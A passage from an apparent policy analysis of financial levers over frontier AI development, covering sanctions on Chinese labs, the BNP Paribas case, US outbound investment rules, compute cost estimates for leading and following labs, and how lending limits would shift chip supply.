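The Commerce Department uses the Entity List to control exports, and in the three departments' words, "the law follows the goods". The list is not a financial sanction, so a bank can lend to a listed company and an American fund can buy its shares. But a bank can be penalized for knowingly financing an illegal export, so some banks are probably cautious about listed companies anyway.

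Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese AI developers in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). The same week, a White House official accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips for its Kimi K3 model, but Nvidia's chief executive disputed the accusation, according to Stan's *White House* (2026).

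In October the government blocked a much smaller target, Zhisuan, a start-up founded by a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted of stealing AI secrets. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that it also blocked MiraclePlus, which had given Zhisuan seed money for a stake, and three related entities. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) also bars the MiraclePlus funds from American bank transfers and currency trades, and limits their loans from American lenders to $10 million a year. These restrictions add little, since blocking already forbids nearly all dealings.

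This case shows that Washington can sanction a Chinese lab's investors as well as the lab. However, two of the blocked funds are yuan funds, which can still raise and invest money inside China. The sanctions were also imposed for theft, under a law that doesn't cover labs that have stolen nothing.

### BNP Paribas

The French bank BNP Paribas paid a large penalty for hiding sanctioned customers. It admitted moving at least $8.83 billion through the American financial system for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients between 2004 and 2012.

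A Sudanese bank with a dollar account at BNP's Geneva subsidiary would transfer money to another account there, held by a "satellite bank" in a country not under sanctions. A day or two later, the satellite bank would send the same amount through a bank in New York. The New York bank's software found no Sudanese name because BNP and its partners had left it out, according to the US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*.

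BNP forfeited the full $8.83 billion in payments and paid a $140 million fine, according to the US Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Sentenced*. If the bank had earned 1% on the payments, the penalty would have been about a hundred times its revenue from them. Thirteen employees left, including the chief operating officer. New York's banking regulator made BNP suspend dollar clearing for a year in the business lines most involved.

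These penalties explain why banks take sanctions seriously. But they came years after most of the payments, and a lab that hid its rent payments for six months could finish a training run long before anyone noticed. Regulators also did not completely shut BNP out of the dollar system. Firstpost reports that BNP planned to clear the affected payments through another bank. In 2026, BNP was a lead arranger of the financing for Anthropic's chips.

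### The outbound investment rules

The Treasury's current outbound rules apply to American investors and the foreign companies they control. An American may not buy a private stake in a Chinese developer whose model was designed for certain military or surveillance uses, or took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. For many less capable models, the investor only has to notify the Treasury.

Training DeepSeek's V3 model took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a third of that limit. An American could therefore have invested in a developer at that scale after filing a notice, unless one of the bans on particular uses applied. Few investors have filed. The US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) counts about 100 notices for chips and AI combined in the program's first 21 months. The rules may have deterred investors, but many had already left China for other reasons.

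Congress gave the program a permanent legal basis in December 2025 through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. The Treasury proposed new rules under the act on October 22, 2026, and is taking comments until December 7.

The Treasury's main proposed change for AI would extend its ban to private investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, whatever its size, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). If a company is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, the Treasury would also ban investments in it that now require only a notice. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) calls the prohibitions uncharacteristically broad for an administration that has mostly loosened technology controls. Investors may find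 it hard to tell which companies the ban would leave out, because so many Chinese companies write some AI software.

The proposal exempts investments of $50,000 or less and many financial investments, including stock purchases (Wiseman and Tang, 2026, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*). An American fund might therefore be unable to invest in Moonshot while it is private, but could buy Zhipu's shares on the Hong Kong exchange unless the government put Zhipu on the military-industrial list. A Chinese lab that lost its American venture investors would have one more reason to go public early.

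### SenseTime and Zhipu

In December 2021, the Treasury added SenseTime, which is best known for facial recognition, to that list a week before the company's planned Hong Kong IPO. Three days later SenseTime postponed the IPO and promised to refund investors, according to Lau (2021), *SenseTime postpones its Hong Kong IPO after Washington blocked U.S. investment*.

The following week, SenseTime offered the same 1.5 billion shares in the same price range. It had dropped its overseas cornerstone investors (large buyers who commit before a public sale) and relied on Chinese ones, according to Wei (2021), in *SenseTime Revives Hong Kong IPO, Sheds Overseas Cornerstone Investors*. Cornerstone commitments still rose from $450 million to about $511 million, or 67% of the offering, Murdoch reports.

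SenseTime raised HK$5.78 billion ($743 million), at the bottom of its price range. Even if the ban were the only reason it missed the top of the range, the ban would have cost it about HK$210 million, or 3.5%, which implies a replacement rate of about 96%. The listing was less than two weeks late. Chinese state-backed investors made this possible for one medium-sized sale, but they might not have done so for ten at once.

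The ban may have cost SenseTime more later. The company warned at the time that losing American investors could hurt future fundraising (Reuters, *SenseTime relaunches $767m Hong Kong IPO*, 2021). It has since raised HK$2.5 billion and HK$3.15 billion in two share sales (Clifford Chance, 2025; The Bamboo Works, *SenseTime to raise $405 million via share placement at 8.6% discount*). Together these raised about as much as the listing, but SenseTime had to sell 3.4 billion shares instead of 1.5 billion. Years of losses and stronger competitors probably explain much of the lower share price.

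Zhipu's case is simpler because it never faced an investment ban. The Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in January 2025. Two months later it raised money from state-backed investors in three cities, and a year later it went public in Hong Kong. The Entity List designation was meant to cut off Zhipu's supply of American technology, but it didn't bar investors of any nationality from buying the shares.

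Studies of Russian companies after the 2014 sanctions show that such measures can hurt firms, but that a government can offset the harm. *The Sword and the Shield* (Daniel Ahn and Rodney Ludema, 2020) found that sanctioned firms on average lost revenue, assets and staff compared with similar firms. Firms that the Russian government considered strategic did better than the others, which suggests that the state protected them. *Sanctions and Misallocation* (Dzhamilya Nigmatulina, 2022) found that government support left sanctioned firms with more capital than they would otherwise have had, and that this harmed the rest of the economy. China's government considers AI strategic and has far more money than Russia's, so it could probably protect a few labs from a loss of foreign funding.

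### Ways around the dollar

The Malaysian data center could ask the lab to pay in yuan. China's payment system, CIPS, moves yuan between banks without going through New York. Indirect participants from outside mainland China made up 65% of the system's participants in early 2026, up from 57% six years earlier (FXC Intelligence, 2026).

Paying in yuan takes the American bank out of the deal but doesn't protect the Malaysian bank from secondary sanctions. In December 2023 Washington threatened to cut off foreign banks that served Russia's arms industry. Large Chinese banks then delayed or refused many payments from Russia, including some in yuan, because they had too much dollar business to risk.

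China can route payments that risk US sanctions through a bank with little dollar business to lose. The United States cut the Bank of Kunlun off from its financial system in 2012 for serving Iranian banks, but the bank kept handling Chinese trade with Iran for years. A bank like this could pay a Chinese lab's foreign bills if the recipients and their banks were willing to accept the money. However, a foreign data center paid this way would still need dollars to buy more Nvidia chips.

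A blocked lab would have little need for any of this in China, where it can borrow yuan from state banks, rent computing from Alibaba or Huawei and collect its revenue in yuan. Its main problem would be the quality and supply of Chinese chips. SenseTime said it would use some of the HK$3.15 billion from its share sale to buy more domestically made components, and its *Annual Report 2025* lists only Chinese banks as its principal bankers.

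A lab could also hide behind an intermediary in a third country that rents computing power and pays in dollars, much as BNP's clients hid behind satellite banks. The intermediary may have little to lose, but the data center and its bank could face penalties if someone connected the intermediary to the lab.

### Who is exposed

Full blocking sanctions would cut off a Chinese lab that sells mostly at home from foreign investors and from customers who pay from abroad. If those customers provided 10% of its revenue and it kept the rest, the sanctions would hurt it less than a bad year. Alibaba is much more exposed than Zhipu because it sells goods and cloud services around the world and is listed in New York.

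**A Chinese lab that rents computing abroad** could lose it within days of being sanctioned. The companies it rents from need Nvidia's chips, and their banks need access to dollar payments through New York. Neither the companies nor their banks would want to risk losing these for one customer. But the November chip rule already threatens these rentals, so sanctions would mostly add a second penalty for the same deal.

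A Gulf fund has the most to lose from blocking sanctions but is the least likely to face them, given its government's military ties to Washington. Still, if Washington threatened sanctions over investments in Chinese labs, the fund would probably give them up. Even if Abu Dhabi's largest sovereign fund had bought every share in MiniMax's $620 million listing, its investment would have equalled less than 0.1% of what the UAE has in the United States.

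A European lab such as Mistral would have the hardest time surviving blocking sanctions. It relies on American chips and cloud companies, and European banks would probably close its accounts to protect their own access to dollars. European law forbids companies to obey some American sanctions, but most large European companies still left Iran when the United States restored sanctions on it in 2018. An American president would need an extraordinary reason to impose such sanctions on an ally's leading AI company.

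Financial sanctions threaten labs outside China and the United States more than Chinese labs that sell at home, and hardly threaten American labs. They could help enforce an international agreement to limit AI by making it costly for a lab to move to a small country that hadn't signed, but they could do much less to bring China into such an agreement.

### Retaliation and the dollar's role

China can answer sanctions with its own restrictions, and it controls most of the world's supply of processed rare earths, which manufacturers need for motors and electronics. Fear of escalation has already protected one lab. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reports that the White House held back from putting DeepSeek on the Entity List before President Trump's 2026 meeting with Xi Jinping. Full blocking sanctions would be a larger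 step than an Entity List designation. Beijing strongly opposed even the October sanctions on a start-up and its backers, according to *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (ABC News, 2026).

A 2021 Chinese law also lets companies sue anyone who helps carry out foreign sanctions against them. A bank with branches in Shanghai and New York could therefore face US penalties for serving a sanctioned Chinese lab and a lawsuit in China for dropping it.

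Blocking a large company can also hurt the country that does it. In April 2018 the Treasury blocked the Russian aluminium producer Rusal, and the world price of aluminium rose by about 30% within two weeks. The Treasury soon gave customers more time to end their contracts and lifted the sanctions the following January. If the Treasury blocked Alibaba, it would probably back down in a similar way, because Alibaba has so many foreign suppliers and customers.

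Each use of the dollar as a weapon gives other countries a reason to avoid it. This drawback builds slowly, and there is little sign yet that many countries have moved away from the dollar. In June 2026 the dollar accounted for 59.1% of the value of payments over Swift, the main network for messages between banks, and the euro for 13.9%, according to Trade Treasury Payments' *Offshore Renminbi (RMB) payment flows and clearing centres* (2026). The yuan's share has mostly stayed between 2% and 5% since 2021, according to Swift's *Global Currency Tracker* (2026). These figures understate the yuan's share of payments because they leave out those whose messages travel only through CIPS.

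CHIPS has also kept its business since BNP's guilty plea. The average daily value of its payments rose by 29% between 2014 and 2025, a little less than American consumer prices, and then by another 10% in early 2026. Sanctions on a few Chinese labs would hardly affect that value, since the labs' foreign payments are tiny compared with the $2 trillion CHIPS handles each day. Secondary sanctions on China's largest state banks might reduce it, because those banks finance much of the world's trade and their customers would immediately need another currency.

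## The least capital needed to stay near the frontier, and who can pay it alone

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of the models it released. A lab that lost its lenders and investors would have to find the full $5 billion, although people often quote the $500 million as the price of a frontier model. The lab would also need a data center.

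### Four different costs

In a final training run, a developer trains the version of a model that it will release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the cost of a run from the number of calculations it takes:

**cost = calculations ÷ (chip's top speed × share of that speed achieved) × price of chip time**

DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, on chips that can each do roughly 10¹⁵ a second. At a third of that speed, the run takes about 2.8 million chip-hours, which cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour. xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, according to Epoch AI. That is 150 times as many, so it would have cost about $850 million at the same price and efficiency, though newer chips do the work more cheaply. *The price of the frontier*, by Poleg, puts the most expensive run known by July 2026 in the hundreds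 of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4.

A year of research computing includes experiments, producing artificial training data and training models that the lab never releases, as well as the final runs. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on this in 2025 and another $2.7 billion on serving users. Its total computing bill rose to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of its computing in the first half of the year served customers. If research took two thirds of the third-quarter bill, Anthropic was spending on it at a rate of about $27 billion a year.

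Serving users is the easiest of these costs to finance, because they pay for it. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 (see EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026)). Less than $3 billion of that went to serving customers, who paid it $16.3 billion, so a lab short of money would gain nothing by turning customers away.

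| Cost | Recent estimate |
|---|---|
| One final training run | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
| A year of research computing, including final runs | About $27 billion (Anthropic, third-quarter rate) |
| A year of serving users | About $13 billion (Anthropic, third-quarter rate) |
| A one-gigawatt data center | $38 billion to build and equip, then $0.9 billion a year to run |

Anthropic uses a much larger share of its computing for research than the 30% assumed in the earlier example of a lab protecting its training. If a lab that used two thirds of its computing for research lost 5% of its total, it would have to cut everything else by 15%, instead of 7%, to leave research untouched. Protecting research would then cost it a lot of revenue.

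These estimates quickly become outdated. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic together expected to spend nearly $65 billion in 2026 on training and running models, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Kim (2026). OpenAI alone has committed to about $50 billion of computing this year, Epoch AI reports, and Anthropic had spent almost $19 billion by the end of September.

### What a gigawatt costs

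The data-center figures in the table come from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The $38 billion per gigawatt is close to the $41 billion implied by Van Nieuwerburgh's representative campus. The debt behind Anthropic's TPUs and data centers implies a similar figure, at most about $45 billion per gigawatt. That adds the TPU deal's $34.5 billion, which covers a little over a gigawatt, to $10.6 billion per gigawatt for buildings, from $15.2 billion of debt for 1.43 gigawatts.

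To compare building with renting, Epoch AI spreads the up-front cost over the equipment's life and adds the cost of capital. Each dollar spent on servers then counts as 24 cents a year, and each dollar spent on buildings as 13 cents. Including running costs, the gigawatt costs about $8.5 billion a year. That would be about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasted only three years, and $7 billion if it lasted seven. Uncertainty about how long chips last, which worries lenders, therefore also makes the cost of frontier research hard to estimate.

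Announced rental deals are a poor guide to the price. Anthropic's $100 billion commitment to Amazon secures up to 5 gigawatts, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Spread evenly over ten years, that is about $2 billion a year for each gigawatt, less than a quarter of Epoch's figure for the cost of ownership. Amazon's own chips may be cheaper than Nvidia's, but the gap more likely exists because the $100 billion is a minimum and Anthropic will pay more if it uses all 5 gigawatts.

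Labs that can't commit to multi-year contracts pay more for computing. In the third quarter Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing, about half of its total, on short-term contracts. Anthropic, quoted by Rijo, says this computing "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its long contracts. A financial lever that made suppliers and lenders unwilling to back long contracts could therefore raise a lab's research costs even without cutting off its funding.

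### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek's cost estimate for V3, published in December 2024, covered only the official training run. It excluded staff costs and the cost of earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek had been clear about this, but many readers took the estimate to mean that anyone could now build a frontier model for a few million dollars. If final runs were the same share of DeepSeek's research computing as they were at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, the full computing bill would have been between $25 million and $58 million.

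The $2 an hour was also an assumed rental price. Buying the 2,048 chips at, for example, $30,000 each would have cost about $61 million. V3 was still cheap for its performance. SemiAnalysis found that it matched GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model released seven months earlier, on a combined score from four tests. But the $5.6 million is better evidence of what it cost to catch up in 2024 than of what it costs to lead now. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity equals about 1.7 million H100 chips, more than 800 times the number of chips DeepSeek used.

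### Cheaper to match, more expensive to lead

Epoch AI calculates that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Its *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year. Training has also become more efficient, but more slowly. An earlier Epoch study of language models released between 2012 and 2023 found that the computing needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement a year.

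Frontier developers have used these savings to attempt more, and their costs have risen. Epoch AI studied 45 past frontier models and found that the cost of final training runs grew 2.4-fold a year. Poleg's figure of a tenfold rise since GPT-4 is roughly a doubling each year, so growth may have slowed a little. Total computing costs are growing faster, at about fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

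A simple formula combines the two trends. If the leader's spending grows by a factor *g* each year and methods become *e* times more efficient, a follower *t* years behind needs this share of what the leader spends today:

**follower's share = 1 ÷ (g × e)ᵗ**

The table uses 2.8 for *e*, 2 for the growth of final-run costs, and 4 for the growth of research budgets. The 4 is based on the assumption that Anthropic's research budget grows as fast as its total computing bill.

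| Time behind the leader | Share of the leader's final-run cost | Share of the leader's research budget |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 65% | 55% |
| 6 months | 42% | 30% |
| 1 year | 18% | 9% |
| 2 years | 3% | 1% |

If a final training run at the frontier costs $500 million today, a developer willing to stay two years behind could do its own for about $15 million. Cutting off funding can keep a developer away from the frontier, but it is much less effective at keeping it from matching the frontier models of two years ago. The $15 million estimate assumes that efficiency gains reach everyone at once. If the leader kept its methods secret, the follower would have to spend a larger share of the frontier cost.

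### How far behind the followers are

Most measurements of the lag compare closed models, which developers run on their own computers, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, so the comparison is also some evidence of how far behind developers with less money and fewer chips are.

The researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the same index of test scores, shows that the lag was nearly 10 months two years earlier, when DeepSeek released V3, and 2 to 3.5 months by mid-2026. Only 23 of the 324 open models it tracks advanced the open frontier when they came out, so most open developers are further behind than the best one.

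Other tests give longer lags. Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months, using an index that combines many tests. In October, Epoch found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten through most of 2025. A model that far behind can still do damage. Epoch reports that GLM-5.3, from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

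Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. All these comparisons use released models. The leading labs have stronger unreleased models, so the true lag is probably a few months longer than the headline figures.

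### What followers take from the leaders

A developer at the frontier has to test many ideas that fail. A follower can skip much of this testing by reading the leaders' papers, studying how their models behave or training on those models' answers (distillation). Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of distilling its Claude models through more than 13 million exchanges.

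If followers save on exploration, final runs should take up a larger share of their research computing. Denain and Wu found that the share was 9.6% at OpenAI, 12.3% at Zhipu and 22.6% at MiniMax. At OpenAI's ratio, MiniMax would have needed about $330 million of research computing for the same final runs instead of the $141 million it spent, and Zhipu about $277 million instead of $216 million. By this measure, followers save between a fifth and three fifths of what they would have spent at OpenAI's ratio.

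The evidence is thin, though, as Denain and Wu acknowledge. Their estimates cover three companies and have wide error ranges, and MiniMax's high share depends heavily on one family of video models. Without those models, its share falls to about 12%, almost the same as Zhipu's. The ratio also leaves out savings within the final training run, such as needing less training because a developer can train its model on a leader's answers.

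Followers may find it harder to keep up if leaders publish less and get better at blocking distillation. The delay of Zhipu's GLM-5.5 suggests this has started. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that whether open models keep up in the long run depends more on economics than on ability, because revenue attracts the investment that pays for the next model. According to Epoch, China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

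### The yearly bill for leading and for following

Anthropic spends about $27 billion a year on computing for research. If OpenAI also devotes two thirds of its $50 billion in computing spending to research, its figure would be about $33 billion. The leaders therefore each choose to spend around $30 billion a year on research computing, though a more frugal lab might manage with less.

Developers also have staff and other costs beyond computing. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that computing and infrastructure made up just over half of Anthropic's $34.5 billion of expenses in the first nine months of 2026. Much of the rest wasn't paid in cash, because Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares. A government laboratory or a lab that investors had abandoned couldn't pay its staff this way.

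For a follower six months behind, 30% of the leader's research budget is $9 billion a year. Zhipu has followed at about that distance for far less. It spent $216 million on rented research computing in the year to June 2025. If that annual bill has since grown as fast as OpenAI's or Anthropic's, it would be between $1.9 billion and $3.5 billion by the end of 2026. It may well be lower, since Zhipu's listing raised only about $560 million. A minimum of $2 billion to $9 billion a year seems reasonable, though only a developer that can learn from the leaders could stay near the frontier at the low end.

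These figures assume that someone else owns the data centers. A lab that nobody would rent or lend to would have to pay for construction first. At Epoch's figure of $8.5 billion per gigawatt per year, $30 billion a year pays for about 3.5 gigawatts, which would cost roughly $134 billion to build. Landlords and their lenders therefore save the lab from raising more than four years of computing costs in advance. Following the frontier would take between $9 billion and $40 billion up front.

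### Who could pay alone

The table compares each actor's own money with $30 billion a year for leading and $2 billion to $9 billion for following. The cash measures differ, so small differences between rows mean little. Several rows are scaled up from a single quarter or half-year.

| Actor | Own money per year | Could it lead? | Could it follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $168 billion of operating cash flow | Yes | Yes |
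| Meta | About $131 billion of operating cash flow | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | About $8 billion left after paying for research | Yes, at early 2026 spending | Yes |
| OpenAI | Revenue of over $40 billion, computing of about $50 billion | No | Probably, with far less research |
| SpaceX | Capital expenditure exceeds revenue | Probably not | Probably |
| ByteDance and Tencent | $50–58 billion each | Has the money but not the chips | Yes |
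| Alibaba | About $9 billion of operating cash flow | No | Probably |
| Gulf sovereign funds | $136 billion of investment forecast for 2026 | Only with American chips | Yes, with chips |
| British government | About $27 billion for all research | Only by giving up other research | Yes |
| Indian government | About $0.25 billion for its AI programme | No | Not on this budget |

The hyperscalers can pay far more easily than other developers, because $30 billion is only about 4% of their combined capital expenditure this year. If every lender refused them, they could protect their frontier research by canceling other data centers. But money doesn't guarantee success, since Meta has had enough for years and isn't in the lead.

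Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, after paying for its research. The company had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion, so it reached the frontier after using up surprisingly little of their money, about $10 billion. This was possible partly because Amazon, Google and their lenders had paid for the data centers.

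Anthropic can pay the first year's bill on its contracts from its savings and its revenue of $68 billion a year, but it can't pay the later bills for long unless its sales keep growing. MarketWatch reports that, of the $895 billion Anthropic has committed, $69.8 billion falls due by the end of September 2027 and a total of $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, with the rest stretching to 2045. The earlier estimate of $90 billion a year assumed that payments were spread evenly over ten years. They are lower than that at first, but average about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030.

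*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue also grew quickly, from an annual rate of $13 billion to more than $40 billion in the year to August. OpenAI would still need outside money to maintain its current spending. Without that money, it could probably cut research to $9 billion a year and stay in business as a follower, though customers who pay for the best model might leave.

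SpaceX gets part of its money from a competitor, Anthropic, which agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing at its Colossus sites through May 2029, according to InterCapital. That is $15 billion a year, half the estimated cost of leading and about 25% of SpaceX's annualized third-quarter revenue. Either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX can't count on the income when it plans a model that takes a year to develop.

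Governments could pay if they wanted to. The United States spends more than $800 billion a year on defence, so the $30 billion needed to lead would be a large but feasible programme. Leading would cost Britain more than its entire government research budget, which was £20.4 billion for 2025–26. In 2024, India approved about $1.25 billion over five years for its national AI programme. A group of middle-sized countries could share the cost of following, but they would have to agree on where to put the data centres and would still need to buy the chips.

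The cost of leading is also rising. If research budgets kept growing fourfold a year, leading would cost about $120 billion a year by late 2027. That is more than 70% of Amazon's present operating cash flow, over 90% of Meta's, and far more than Tencent or ByteDance could afford. Anthropic's contracts suggest slower growth, with its computing bill rising from about $40 billion a year now to at least $70 billion over the next twelve months. Even at that pace, the leaders' research would cost more than $50 billion a year, about as much as ByteDance earned in 2025.

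## Whether financial restraint slows the frontier or moves it

When a neocloud can't get a loan, it cancels its order for chips, and the supplier looks for another buyer. If the supplier finds one, the limit on lending changes who owns the chips but not how many are running. If no one else buys them, fewer are running, and frontier AI probably slows down.

### Three limits on lending

Each limit in the table halves the AI funding from the institutions it covers. The cut in spending again equals *s × f × (1 − r)*. For example, the top of the range for all American regulated finance is 51% × 0.5 × 2/3 = 17%.

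| | US banks alone | All US regulated finance | Main Western markets together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI spending covered (*s*) | 6–11% | 29–51% | 46–65% |
| Fraction removed (*f*) | Half | Half | Half |
| Replacement rate (*r*) | 1/3 to 9/10 | 1/3 to 2/3 | 1/5 to 1/2 |
| Cut in spending | 0.3–3.7% | 5–17% | 11–26% |
| Delay if spending doubles every year | 2–20 days | 26–98 days | 64–157 days |

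The bank figures come from the earlier estimates. Several assumptions behind the other two columns are guesses, because nobody seems to have published how much AI debt each country's regulated institutions hold. Hyperscalers' own cash covers 32% to 43% of the buildout, which leaves 57% to 68% for lenders. The assumed share of the lenders' portion is half to three quarters for American banks, insurers, pension plans and bond funds, and 80% to 95% for regulated institutions in the United States, Europe, Japan and Canada together.

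The replacement rate falls as the limit widens, because the insurers and bond funds that would otherwise take over from the banks face the same rule. A Western limit would remove roughly $275 billion to $485 billion a year in funding. If Gulf sovereign funds put all $136 billion they are expected to invest in 2026 into AI, they would replace between 28% and 50% of it. The table's upper rate of one half is therefore on the high side, unless hyperscalers and suppliers also provided large sums.

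These shares leave out equity. If the limits also stopped regulated investors from buying equity in labs, OpenAI and newer labs would lose more than the table shows.

### Who would lose computing and who would gain it

A limit on American banks would mainly hurt neoclouds without a creditworthy customer and developers with half-finished data centers. Companies that other lenders trust would benefit. *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026), a commentary on AI credit, argues that lenders now want a source of repayment that doesn't depend on the price of computing. It quotes Elon Musk's claim in October that SpaceX had "closed $40B of debt for GPUs", helped by its income from satellites and launches. A neocloud has no separate income like this, so if the price of computing fell, its revenue and the value of its chips would fall together.

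SpaceX's advantage would shrink if the limit covered all American regulated finance, because SpaceX spends more than it earns and needs to borrow too. Oracle would probably lose the most among the large companies, and OpenAI would lose some of the capacity Oracle is building for it. Anthropic would struggle to repeat its chip deals. Microsoft would be best placed to buy what the others gave up, since it was the only one of the five hyperscalers with positive free cash flow in the third quarter. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta would also have to borrow less, but each could protect its frontier research by cancelling other projects.

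European and Japanese lenders would also gain business. This wouldn't necessarily move chips abroad, because a Japanese bank can finance a data center in Texas.

If the main Western markets acted together, that route would mostly close. SoftBank would find it harder to refinance the loans behind its OpenAI investment, and a European lab like Mistral would have fewer places to borrow. Hyperscalers with cash and developers with Gulf money would benefit. Chinese developers would gain relative to American ones, although they wouldn't automatically get more chips.

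### What happens to cancelled orders

Suppose companies with plenty of cash order 80,000 chips, companies that depend on loans order 40,000, and factories can make only 100,000. If suppliers divide the chips in proportion to orders, the cash-rich companies get about 67,000 and the borrowers 33,000. A limit on lending then halves the borrowers' orders to 20,000. The factories still sell all 100,000 chips, so total computing doesn't change, but the cash-rich companies now get the full 80,000 they ordered and the borrowers' share falls from a third to a fifth.

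Now suppose the factories can make 120,000 chips, so everyone gets a full order before the limit. After it, the factories sell only 100,000, and total computing growth is 17% lower than it would have been.

Applying the same 20% of excess orders to the three cases gives very different results from the first table:

| | Cut in new computing if chips are plentiful | Cut if orders exceed supply by 20% |
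|---|---|---|
| US banks alone | 0.3–3.7% | None |
| All US regulated finance | 5–17% | 0–0.4% |
| Main Western markets together | 11–26% | 0–11% |

The 20% is only an illustration. Suppliers don't publish how many orders they can't fill, and some buyers probably order more than they need because they expect to receive less. If half of the excess orders were inflated this way, a limit on lending would start to reduce total computing much sooner.

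Lower chip prices could also soften the effect. Nvidia had a gross margin of 74.8% in the quarter to October 25, 2026, so a chip sold for $100 cost about $25 to supply. If buyers' budgets fell by 17%, Nvidia could cut its prices by 17%, sell just as many chips and still have a margin of about 70%. The loss would fall mainly on Nvidia's shareholders. Buildings and electricity don't have such high margins, so price cuts would offset less of the budget cut for a whole campus.

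A hyperscaler that can afford another 20,000 chips also needs spare space and power to use them. Feeley cites research by Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory, which found that the median power project completed in 2025 took 61 months from its request for a grid connection to the start of commercial operation. If the cancelled order came from a neocloud whose building is ready, the hyperscaler may have to rent or buy the building along with the chips.

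### Are chips scarce in late 2026?

Most of the evidence points to a shortage. TSMC, which manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, couldn't meet third-quarter demand for its most advanced production or for CoWoS, which packages processors with memory. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reports that TSMC was reallocating this capacity and had given more to Amazon's chip unit. TSMC therefore already shifts capacity between buyers as a normal part of its business. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026) also reported shortages of optical parts and circuit boards.

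Rents rose too. The rental price of the H100, which came out in 2022, had fallen by about 57% between late 2023 and October 2025, according to a SemiAnalysis index that Feeley cites. But by early September 2026, an hour on an H100 cost $3.28, 22% more than a month earlier. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* ("Even Nvidia's old H100 becomes scarce"), attributes the rise to companies that couldn't get enough newer chips. The neocloud Nebius raised its hourly prices for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21%, effective October 1, according to Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices*.

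Some evidence points in the other direction. *‘I don’t even need you guys’* (Dina, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, warned finance staff that the largest cloud companies intended to buy alternatives to Nvidia's chips. Nvidia therefore had more wafers and memory on order than it needed. The same change may explain both Nvidia's surplus and Broadcom's shortage, since Broadcom helps make the chips that Google and others use instead of Nvidia's.

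GPU rental prices had also stopped moving together by late November. In one week the price of renting Nvidia's B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52 an hour, while the newer B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85 (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026). The new limits on renting to Chinese companies may explain part of the B300's fall. In December Musk said that rents were rising sharply for large clusters with fast links and falling for smaller systems without them (EconoTimes, *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise*, 2026). He has an interest in saying this because his company rents out large clusters, but it fits the other evidence. The shortage is therefore probably worst for the large clusters that frontier training needs.

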